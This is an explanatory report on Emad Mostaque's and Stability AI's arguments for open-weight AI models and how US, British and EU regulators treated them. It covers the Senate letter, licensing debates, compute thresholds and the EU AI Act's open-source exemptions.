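# Emad Mostaque on AI regulation and exemptions for open-source models

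## Who Mostaque is and what the dispute over open models is about

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi businessman and former hedge fund manager. He co-founded Stability AI, a London company that makes AI models for images, text, audio and video, and ran it until March 2024. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, and let anyone download it. Mostaque has argued ever since for open models, which anyone can download, run and alter because their developers publish the parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what a model does.

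When lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union were considering how to regulate AI in 2023, Mostaque and his company asked them to leave room for open models. That year he also signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The two positions are compatible but in tension, because a limit on the most powerful models has to be enforced against someone, and once an open model is released there may be no one to enforce it against.

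### From Stable Diffusion to the Intelligent Internet

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, not Mostaque, with leading the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI supplied computing power. In *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Mostaque said the computing cost perhaps $5 million, including failed experiments.

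Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights and code, whereas OpenAI kept DALL-E 2, the best-known rival, on its own servers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* set out the terms. The licence allowed commercial use, made users responsible for using the model lawfully and ethically, and required them to include the licence with every copy they passed on. The package included a classifier that removed undesirable images by default, but users could easily adjust it. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good gaming card.

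Criticism came within weeks. In a September 2022 letter to two White House officials, which Vote Smart reproduces, the California congresswoman Anna Eshoo complained that people had immediately used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and pornography, some of it showing real people. She wrote that Stability AI had taken "no discernable steps" against such misuse before release. That charge goes too far, since the licence and the classifier both existed. She was right, though, to object that the model came without "hard restrictions", because neither a licence term nor a filter that the user controls will stop a user who means harm.

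Investors were keener and valued Stability AI at $1 billion in 2022. On 22 March 2024 the company announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and as a director "to pursue decentralized AI". He explained on X, "The concentration of power in AI is bad for us all," as quoted in Maginative's *Stability AI's CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns*. He also argued that his own shares gave him too much power over Stability AI, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*.

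Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, gave a less flattering account. Senior staff had been leaving for months, the company had explored a sale, and Coatue Management, one of its largest investors, had called on Mostaque to step down. The two accounts are compatible, because Mostaque may have believed the reason he gave even though investors wanted him out, and his next venture followed from that reason.

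That venture is the Intelligent Internet, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution. He wants openly published models for health care, education and government, built from datasets that anyone can inspect, and he calls the goal "universal basic AI". The plan has three tiers. Large national or international computing centres would maintain common bodies of knowledge and train the main models. Smaller installations, such as one in a hospital, would adapt those models to local records and needs. Personal assistants would run on people's own laptops and phones. He planned to pay for the computing with a digital coin modelled on Bitcoin, with a fixed supply of 21 million. The coin's design was still unfinished when he spoke. In a later Cognitive Revolution interview, *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, he presented the coin-funded, collectively owned system alongside his book *The Last Economy*.

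### Open models and fine-tuning

Models described as "open" vary considerably. Ben Brooks, who was Stability AI's head of public policy, used the word for "any models with publicly available parameters" (Brooks, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). By that definition a model is open even if its developer keeps the training data secret or its licence forbids some uses, as Stable Diffusion's does. Mostaque came to find this definition too loose. In the December 2024 interview he called the wide use of models with published weights but undisclosed data one of the worrying decisions in AI, because whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that others cannot easily detect. He gave Meta's Llama and the Chinese Qwen models as examples.

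Publication matters so much because of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. To train a base model, a developer starts with random parameters and gives the model a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or removing noise from a picture. Software measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Fine-tuning repeats the same steps, but it starts with the finished parameters and uses a far smaller dataset, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers or pictures in one artist's style. Because the model already has its general abilities, a little more training is enough to change how it uses them.

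A bank can fine-tune an open model on its own client records without sending them to an outside firm. Brooks pointed out that developers can fine-tune small models on desktop hardware, and can use fine-tuning to reduce bias or toxic output. But a user who has the weights can also train a model to stop refusing requests, or to produce the kinds of images its developer removed from the training data.

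### Why open release is hard to regulate

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor what customers ask for, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Meta lost this control over its language model LLaMA in 2023. It had offered the model only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days, and Meta could not get it back. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, includes the complaint that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

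Brooks conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, but listed several partial defences. Developers can clean the training data and train the model towards safer behaviour before release. Companies that host a model can filter its inputs and outputs. Laws against fraud, defamation and hacking apply whatever tool people use, and other AI systems can help detect misuse. Open release weakens some of these defences more than others. Fine-tuning can undo much of the developer's work, and a host's filters cover only people who use the model through that host. Laws and detection tools still apply, but they tend to act after someone has made something harmful. Whether that is enough depends on how severe the harm could be, and a fake photograph is far less dangerous than help with a biological weapon. The dispute over open models therefore often becomes a dispute about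 what the models can do.

The other difficulty is assigning responsibility. In its May 2023 letter to the US Senate, Stability AI (2023) listed seven kinds of actor in an AI system: providers of computing power, compilers of datasets, model developers, services that host models, makers of applications, users, and platforms such as social media that spread the output. Sometimes one company fills most of these roles, but with an open model they are often split among unconnected parties. Researchers at Runway and in Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI backed it, and the firm Hugging Face hosted the weights. A hobbyist might then fine-tune the model on photographs of an actress, a website might offer the result to the public, and a visitor might use it to make a pornographic fake. A law that places every duty on "the provider" must specify which of these parties that is.

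Brooks concluded that lawmakers should not assume that a single firm is in control, and should leave liability to ordinary product law. Eshoo's letter supports the opposite view, because the developer chose to publish the model, could foresee how some people would use it, and was the last party able to prevent all such uses at once. Much of the disagreement over exemptions is about whether giving up control by publishing a model should reduce a developer's duties or increase them.

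### The tools lawmakers considered

Government licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission before building or releasing certain models, is the strictest of the tools under discussion. It is unrelated to the software licence that comes with a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported government licensing before the Senate on 16 May 2023, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2023). A company with a legal department and a closed model can apply for permission and promise to supervise its customers, but a university group that wants to publish weights may have no lawyers and cannot honestly promise to supervise the people who use them.

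Reporting duties are milder. They require a developer, or the cloud company that rents out the computers, to tell the authorities about a large training run, but they don't forbid anything. An open-source exemption frees openly released models from some or all of a law's duties. Its drafters have to decide what counts as open, whether a company that earns money from an open model still qualifies, and whether the exemption should stop applying above some level of capability.

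Much of this dispute stems from a fear of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms bend rules or regulators to their own advantage. Brooks warned that mandatory disclosure, notification, audit or licensing would fall hardest on people who share open models. Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that the US government had wanted either to stifle the industry or to arrange matters so that "only a few people can do it", though he named no particular rule. The same suspicion can apply to a company that asks for an exemption covering its own products, since it is also seeking an advantage from the regulator.

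Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models need something to measure, and many have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. For language models a simple estimate works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the steps of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to correct the error. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

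6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This model would fall below a threshold of 10^25, but training it on 24 trillion tokens would put it above. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation counts only those parameters.

A threshold on training compute misses fine-tuning. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, some 150,000 times fewer than the original training, yet it may change the model's behaviour where it matters most. A law with a threshold of 10^25 operations would also not have covered Stable Diffusion, the model that Eshoo complained about. Mostaque recalled that the original model took about 250,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the total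 cannot have exceeded about 2.8 × 10^23, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

### What counts as his view

The evidence for Mostaque's views varies in quality. The best evidence of his views on American policy is the Senate letter of 13 May 2023. He signed the covering letter, which is written in the first person, and Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* presents the attached paper as coming from him. Staff may well have drafted the submission, but it went to the Senate under his name, so it is fair to hold him to its contents.

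Papers by Stability AI's policy staff are careful and specific, and they show what the company wanted while Mostaque ran it. Besides his forum statement, Brooks (2023) presented the company's position to a Senate subcommittee that July in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*. Mostaque may not have agreed with every line of these documents, and their emphasis can differ from his. Brooks urged caution about mandatory disclosure and audits, whereas the letter Mostaque signed had suggested that cloud companies report large training runs.

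Interviews give the most direct account of Mostaque's reasoning, and they are the only one of these sources that continues after he left the company. They are also imprecise. In the Senate letter he called himself "one of the few" AI chief executives to have signed the call for a pause, but by December 2024 he thought he had been the only one. Metz and Bergen reported that he had drawn criticism for statements about the company and his own record that "could stretch belief". His spoken remarks are good evidence of his general attitude at the time, but much weaker evidence for figures or the exact terms of a proposal.

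He also had money at stake. Stability AI told the Senate that paid work adapting its models for other organisations helped to sustain its open research, so a rule that discouraged open release would have hurt its business. At about the same time, the company was seeking investment at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023). He still had a financial interest after he resigned, because the Intelligent Internet's coin would gain from demand for open AI infrastructure. The closed developers who favoured licensing had interests of their own, and Mostaque's do not make his arguments wrong. But his assurances about the safety of open models need independent support, while an admission that goes against the company's interests, such as Brooks's on misuse, deserves more credit than usual.

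## The United States and Britain: oversight, licensing and publicly owned models

### The Senate letter

Mostaque addressed his letter to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee held a hearing on AI oversight three days later. Most of the attached paper is a defence of open models.

Mostaque's first argument for open models is that outsiders can examine them. Researchers and officials who have a model's weights, and preferably its training data, can test it, look for bias and try out fixes, whereas users of a closed model may have to trust what its developer says. He also argued that open models help competition, because a small company can build on a published model without paying to train one, and that they give users independence, because a hospital or ministry that runs its own copy does not rely on a few suppliers. Stability AI compared open models with Linux,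 the open-source operating system that runs on US Navy submarines and SpaceX rockets.

The comparison with Linux holds better for independence than for scrutiny. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading the Linux code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and the company conceded in the same paper that a model's outputs can be hard to explain. Publishing the weights lets many more people experiment on a model, but they may still not learn why it behaves that way.

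The paper ends with five suggestions, which Mostaque offered as subjects for consultation:

- **Compute.** Authorities could encourage cloud companies to report when customers use their services for very large training runs, or for running models on a very large scale.
- **Models.** Organisations that develop highly capable models could receive guidelines on operational and information security, if the models meet "predefined criteria for serious risk". Independent testing should continue in any case.
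- **Applications.** Developers could have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and get consent before collecting their data for training. Medical, legal and financial tools could face reliability standards and audits.
- **Intermediaries.** Social media platforms could use metadata that identifies AI-generated content when they decide what to recommend.
- **Public investment.** The government could pay for better evaluation methods, public computing power and a publicly funded model.

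Mostaque was willing to consider "robust performance requirements" for applications, but suggested only guidelines for models. This suited his company, whose main product was models, but there is also a good reason for it, because the same model can be used for low-risk tasks such as writing poems and high-risk ones such as advising on chemotherapy.

The security guidelines fit awkwardly with the rest of the letter. Information security for a powerful model largely means preventing the theft of its weights, but an open developer publishes them. Mostaque did not explain what such guidelines would require of a company that intended to release its weights.

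Mostaque did not propose a government licence. The paper uses the word "licensing" once, in a list of measures for lawmakers to consider before they regulate, alongside technical standards and best practices. The word probably refers to software licences, because the paper elsewhere counts Stable Diffusion's licence as a safeguard.

### From Altman's licence to voluntary vetting

At the hearing, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a capability threshold and could revoke licences. Both men thought the government should pay special attention to powerful models, but Mostaque had suggested only reports and guidelines.

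Altman wanted to leave models below the threshold alone, so his proposed licence posed no immediate threat to Stability AI, whose first language models had three and seven billion parameters. The threat was that open models were improving quickly, and a fixed threshold would cover more of them every year unless officials kept raising it. That September Brooks told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that an open model funded by the government of Abu Dhabi already rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

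Some proposals set a low threshold for licensing from the start. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed licences for models as capable as GPT-4. The consultancy Gladstone AI wanted to license any model that scored 70 percent or more on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, which would have covered at least 250 open models, according to Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

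President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was closer to Mostaque's suggestion. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to seek permission. The main difference is that Mostaque had wanted cloud companies to do the reporting and had not named a threshold. By the estimate given earlier, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the order's threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens. The original Stable Diffusion was trained with at most 1/350 of the threshold amount.

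Stability AI was still uneasy about such thresholds. In comments to the US telecommunications agency in March 2024, the company called them "coarse proxies for risk" and worried that reporting would lead to licensing. Mostaque resigned that month and did not sign the comments. The company preferred that officials first judge what misuse a model realistically makes possible, then allow for existing safeguards, and intervene only if the remaining risk outweighed the harm to openness. That is a reasonable way to judge a finished model, but it is less useful beforehand, when a developer knows how much computing power it has bought but not what the model will be able to do. Mostaque had been more relaxed about using size as a guide in his letter, writing that larger models "may pose a greater risk" of misuse.

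The company's stronger argument against licensing was that American law generally leaves people free to publish software. It quoted a 1999 ruling in which a federal appeals court treated a licence requirement for publishing encryption code as a restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting rule. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Vetting is more intrusive than the old rule in one respect, since officials examine the model itself and not just a report about it, but developers can decline. By late June Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to formalize the process because they disliked having each release handled case by case.

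### Regulatory capture and concentrated power

Critics of licensing often argue that it would protect the companies already in the lead. A direct statement by Mostaque about such regulatory capture is hard to find. The closest is his complaint to The Cognitive Revolution in December 2024 that the US government had wanted to stifle AI or reserve it for a few, but he did not accuse any company of influencing the government.

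Moonshots with Peter Diamandis published the discussion *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?* on 22 November 2023, during the crisis in which OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. An anonymous summary of the same title reports a different argument. Mostaque reportedly said that fears about artificial general intelligence had "hijacked" the safety debate, and that the resulting caution pushed governments towards central control. He thought containment was impossible anyway and wanted standards for training data, arguing that a model that has never seen information about anthrax will not explain how to make it.

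That argument doesn't depend on capture, because honest officials whom no company had lobbied could still concentrate AI in a few hands by being careful. In a November 2025 interview, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Mostaque complained that OpenAI had barred Ukrainians and Ukrainian content from its image generator for six months in 2022. He called this "a control question", and his complaint involved no regulator. He has said much more about the concentration of power than about how lobbying might produce it.

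Others have also made the capture argument, including people with less at stake than Mostaque. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Lords committee that big technology companies had an interest in closed systems and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". But the danger can come from weak rules as well as strict ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

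In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) suspects open developers of self-interest too. He argues that they use talk of "democratization" and "innovation" to seek exemptions, while their models have done little to disrupt the dominant companies. Mostaque's own later remarks support the second point. In July 2026, almost four years after the release of Stable Diffusion, he described the market for the strongest models as "basically a duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

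Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, replied more generally that not every safety rule amounts to capture, and that even challengers to the big companies were asking for government action. Mostaque had done so in May. A rule is better judged by what it requires than by who supports it. A cloud company's report on a huge training run requires nothing of a university group. A licence that depends on supervising users would shut out open developers even if everyone who voted for it had good motives. The capture argument is therefore much stronger against such licensing than against the reporting rule, which Mostaque's company nevertheless feared.

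### The warning about licensed access

Altman had proposed licences for building AI models, and by July 2026 Mostaque was also worried about licences for using them. In *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it* (2026), an interview with Julian Issa for the podcast Beyond Tomorrow, he asked what would happen "when intelligence gets licensed". He expected providers to check customers' identities and store their prompts, and imagined that people might one day have to convince an AI of their patriotism to get a licence. He thought anything above a basic level of intelligence would be "rationed" and kept by the powerful.

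His example was Anthropic's Fable 5, which had just returned after what he said was an 18-day absence "at the behest of the US government". His account is largely accurate. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, on 12 June, after the government imposed export controls over concerns about the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the order applied to foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, and that the company announced late on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, that the order had been lifted. Global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

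Mostaque left out that the government had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, explained that the company did so because it could not check users' nationality in real time. If anything, this makes his prediction about identity checks more plausible, because a company that can tell who its users are could obey a similar order without shutting everyone out. There was also some rationing of access. Mythos 5 went back first to a group of American organisations under separate government approval, and Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The test of patriotism is still speculation, and the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks.

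Nobody could have withdrawn an open model in this way. American export rules also generally exempt technology its owner has made public, as Stability AI pointed out in its 2024 comments. This is the best recent evidence for the independence argument in the Senate letter. It is also why an official seriously worried about a model's safeguards would want to act before anyone published the weights.

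Mostaque admitted that published weights would not be enough. He told Issa that even if open models caught up, their developers lacked the computing power to serve enough people because chips were scarce. In a clip from the same conversation, *AI Will END Democracy Before We Even Notice*, he defined sovereignty as "freedom from power constricting what you do". On that view, people need some claim on the computers as well as the model, a need his proposals for public ownership are meant to address.

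### Public ownership, from the Senate letter to a British company

Mostaque had already raised the idea of public ownership in the Senate letter. He suggested that Washington fund or procure a model, train it on trusted data, keep it under public oversight and offer it to organisations across the country. He cited as a precedent Britain's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million.

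By September 2023 the taskforce had changed direction and become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the Lords committee that it was recruiting researchers to test models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He did not want companies "marking their own homework". Brooks, who gave evidence beside him, welcomed the taskforce but wanted more support for development behind the frontier. He said France had put €40 million into open-source work while Britain was concentrating on models from a few companies near San Francisco.

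Brooks was happier with the government's March 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators such as those for medicine and finance. He said Stability AI "completely" supported the approach, because safety means different things for a health service chatbot and a social media widget. He also asked ministers to make open innovation and competition an explicit policy aim.

Hogarth agreed that open models had benefits, but he called open release a business strategy rather than altruism. He also pointed out that it leaves governments with no way to shut the models off. Criminals had already fine-tuned open image models to produce child sexual abuse material.

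Brooks then conceded that he expected developers of larger models that might have dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a harmful molecule, to "have to go through that evaluation process" before release. Six months later his company told American officials that any requirement for approval before release would have "a dramatic chilling effect". The two statements are consistent if the evaluation only informs a developer's own decision, but if a failed evaluation can block release, Brooks had described something close to a licence.

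In its report on the inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee (2024) recommended that the government make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, which was part of what Brooks had asked for. But it also warned about regulatory capture and observed that open and closed developers were each seeking rules that favoured them.

Stability AI took part in the Bletchley summit that November. Mostaque's views that month are clearer from the Diamandis discussion three weeks later. According to the anonymous summary, he said the company was training models for about half a dozen countries and planned to hand ownership to their citizens. His slogan was "not your models, not your mind". He now wanted citizens to own the models, whereas under the Senate letter the state would have managed the model for the public.

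His 2026 proposal for Britain goes further, calling for "national champions", AI utilities that a country's people own collectively, according to the summary published with the Issa interview. The British company would start with a valuation of £1, and he is exploring whether to give 1 percent of its equity each year to every child born in the country. The 1 percent must be a yearly total, since at 1 percent per child the first hundred children would own the whole company. Split equally among Britain's roughly 660,000 annual births, it would give each child about one 66-millionth of the company, a stake worth about £150 if the company were valued at £10 billion.

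A stake of that size might eventually pay a child a small dividend, but it would give the child no say in who gets access to the model or on what terms. Whoever appointed the company's managers would control those decisions. If the government appointed them, a national utility could ration access as Mostaque fears, and if everyone depended on it, Britain would have replaced two dominant suppliers with one. Publishing the weights would help, because dissatisfied users could run a copy elsewhere if they could find the computing power.

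Money is the other obstacle. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argued that Britain could not afford to compete with the United States or China at the frontier and should set up a national open-source AI lab instead. A company valued at £1 would still have to buy or rent chips at the market price. Mostaque's best answer may be that a national utility doesn't need to lead the field, since he expects that within a few years a cheap smartphone will match the frontier models of mid-2026. Models of that standard would be enough for many public services, but not for anyone who needs the strongest model available, as Mostaque did during the 18 days without Fable.

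## The EU AI Act: which open models should be exempt

The European Union went further than the United States or Britain and wrote duties for AI models into law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules applied to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and lending. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models, its term for the broadly capable models that many such products run on. These duties would have applied to open models too.

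### The Parliament's draft and Stability AI's reply

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), adopted as amendments on 14 June, favoured open source more in its recitals, which explain a law's purpose but create no duties, than in its articles. Under Recital 12b, putting open-source components on a public repository should not count as placing them on the market. Article 2(5e) exempted such components unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk or subject to the Act's bans or disclosure rules. This exemption did not cover foundation models, and Article 28b applied to them whatever their licence.

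Article 28b required providers to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data for bias, and test their models throughout development with the help of independent experts. They also had to write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, run a quality management system, and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. A large company could manage this, but a student who had fine-tuned someone else's model might not have access to the original training data.

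Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* sets out the company's objections and a clause-by-clause rewrite. The paper has no date or named author, and every page after the first is labelled "Discussion only". It probably dates from autumn 2023, since it responds to the June draft and mentions talks with EU institutions "over the summer", and negotiators settled the final law that December.

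Mostaque was still chief executive then, but nothing in this company document shows that he wrote or approved it. His own remarks on the Act are hard to find. Brooks seems to have handled the matter, since the conference profile *Ben Brooks* says he "engaged closely with the EU" over the Act's treatment of open models.

### The three tests

Stability AI proposed that regulators ask three questions about a model, in order.

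**Is the model capable and versatile enough?** The company thought the draft's definition of a foundation model was so vague that it could cover weather models and the classifiers that websites use to moderate content. Under its own definition, a model had to take inputs from an AI system and return outputs, get its abilities mainly from automated training on large datasets, suit a broad range of applications, and meet further criteria for capability. A model that failed this test would have been exempt from the duties for foundation models. But a public authority would have set the range of applications and the capability criteria later, so small developers still could not have told whether they were covered, which was the company's own complaint about the draft.

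Under the company's changes, sharing a free and open model would not count as placing it on the market unless the developer did so in the course of a commercial activity, or as putting it into service unless the developer meant it for a high-risk system. A free and open model that met neither condition would fall outside the Act. The draft's definition of the market already required a commercial activity, so the more important change was to Article 2(5e), where the company replaced the unconditional denial of the exemption with these conditions.

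The provider of a model meant for a high-risk system would have to comply with Article 28b in full. Other providers would only have to make "best efforts" to follow the general principles of Article 4a: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. This is a much weaker duty than registering a model or having outside experts test it.

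For the second and third tests, the company wanted regulators to infer a developer's intent from its statements about the model, its contracts with the firms using it, and its current and future financial interests, so declaring good intentions would not be enough to pass.

The company also wanted to soften Article 28b for the providers still subject to it. They would follow "best practices" and "widely-available" testing methods instead of the state of the art, which the company thought a few rich firms would define. The draft of Article 28 required a model's developer to supply documentation to firms building high-risk systems. Under the company's version, those firms would have to obtain the documentation they needed from the developer before release. The company argued that an open developer neither controls nor profits from such systems.

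### A hobbyist, a company and a bank

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open language model to write better Portuguese and uploads the result for free. The model may well be versatile enough to pass the first test, but there is no commercial activity or high-risk purpose, so Article 28b would not apply under the company's version. Under the Parliament's draft, the hobbyist might have had to comply with all of Article 28b. If the hobbyist advertised the model as a tool for screening job applicants, that would be evidence of a high-risk purpose, and Article 28b would apply under the company's version too.

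Suppose a company releases a powerful new base model under a free licence and earns money by customising it for clients. That is a commercial activity, so the model is on the market. If the company promotes the model for drafting text and illustrating books, it must make best efforts under Article 4a. If it contracts with a lender to adapt the model for judging loan applications, it must comply with all of Article 28b.

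The third case is a bank that downloads an open model and builds its own system for credit decisions. Lending decisions about individuals are a high-risk use under the Act, so the bank has to meet the rules for such systems, collect the necessary documentation, and use a model that complies with Article 28b. If the model came from a university laboratory that never offered it to banks, the laboratory has no duty to make it comply. Stability AI did not explain whether the bank could do the work itself. The bank could probably run the tests, but it could not check training data that the laboratory had kept secret or thrown away.

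The drafting is also inconsistent here. The company's version of Article 28b covers models intended for high-risk systems, while its version of Article 4a refers to models "deployed or intended to be deployed" in them. Under the second wording, the bank's decision alone might have created duties for the laboratory.

### How far it would have covered Stability AI

The proposed exemption was limited, and its second test would probably have excluded Stability AI's main releases. The company sold services built around its models, and under Recital 12b, which the company did not ask to change, charging for technical support could count as commercial activity. Mozilla's *Openness and AI* also gives Stable Diffusion as an example of a widely commercialised open model from a well-resourced company.

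The third test would have helped Stability AI much more. An image generator for artists is not a high-risk system, so the company would only have had to make its best efforts to comply. It would not have needed independent testing, registration or a summary of its copyrighted training material, which was a sensitive subject because its models had learned from other people's pictures.

This relief did not depend on whether a model was open. The company's version of Article 28b applied only to foundation models intended for high-risk systems. OpenAI could have claimed the same relief for a closed model that it did not offer for high-risk uses. The paper presents the change as help for "everyday developers", but large companies would also have gained from it.

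### Intended use and actual misuse

The main objection is that a developer's intentions are a poor guide to what strangers will do with a model they can copy freely. Mozilla argued in the same piece that people can adapt an open model for any purpose unless the licence forbids it, and that lawmakers should take this into account when they set duties for open developers. The high-risk category mostly covers lawful activities, such as lending, in which mistakes can ruin lives. It does not cover making fake pornography or writing malicious software, so the third test would not have caught the abuses Eshoo complained about in 2022. The developer of a model able to help with a biological weapon would also have owed only best efforts, provided that nobody had intended the model for a high-risk use.

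The paper has a good answer on careless use. Because every high-risk system would need a compliant model, a bank or hospital could not escape the rules by picking a model whose developer had intended a harmless purpose. The paper offers less on deliberate misuse, mainly the arguments that openness lets many people find and fix risks and that small developers could not comply with Article 28b anyway.

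Stability AI gave a better answer in its March 2024 *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It argued for judging open models by how much they add to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, and said there was little evidence that they materially increased the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. That was a fair reason not to regulate small models in 2024. But how much a model adds can change with each generation, and a test of intended use would not detect the change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders argued in November 2026 that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

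### What the final law exempts

EU lawmakers chose capability instead of intended use as the main test for models. In the October 2023 negotiations, the Commission suggested a lower tier with good practice such as documentation and testing, and an upper tier with outside audits, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). This resembled a July position paper from Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others, which Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) introduced. Those groups accepted some baseline duties for all foundation models, whereas Stability AI's second test would have exempted non-commercial open models from all such duties.

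The Act, which came into force in August 2024, has two main provisions on open source. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. This exemption does not extend to models. Article 53(2) applies to what the final text calls general-purpose AI models, and frees their open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving documentation to firms that build on the model. A parallel clause frees open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

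The provider of any open model that counts as general-purpose must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The reason, given in Recital 104, is that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into them. Stability AI had argued in its 2023 paper that small developers could not feasibly produce even a summary of copyrighted training data. Mostaque later worried about open models with undisclosed data, which supports the lawmakers' position, although he wanted people to be able to inspect the data for hidden behaviour, and a summary would not allow that.

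The open-source exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. An open model with 400 billion parameters exceeds that threshold when trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens. Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Stability AI complained in its 2024 comments that all models above the threshold would face the same obligations "without exception". This slightly overstates the rule, because a provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

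If a company released a powerful open model for general use, Stability AI's third test would have required only best efforts, whereas the Act imposes its full set of safety duties. The Act requires little more than the copyright policy and the summary for image models such as Stable Diffusion, which used far less computing power.

### Fine-tuning and paid services

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it would apply these rules. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

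The guidelines give Stability AI most of what it wanted from its first test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Models that can do only a narrow task, such as forecasting the weather or transcribing speech, do not count, even if training them took ten times that many operations.

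The original Stable Diffusion would be a borderline case. The earlier upper limit of 2.8 × 10^23 operations assumed that the chips ran at full speed. During training, chips often run at a third to a half of that speed, which gives about 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

The company did less well on the second test. The Act still defines the market by commercial activity, but the Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. Under Recital 12b of the Parliament's draft, such an upload should not have counted. The provider is usually whoever developed and uploaded the model, not the firm that runs the repository, so the provider of Stable Diffusion 2 would be Stability AI rather than Hugging Face.

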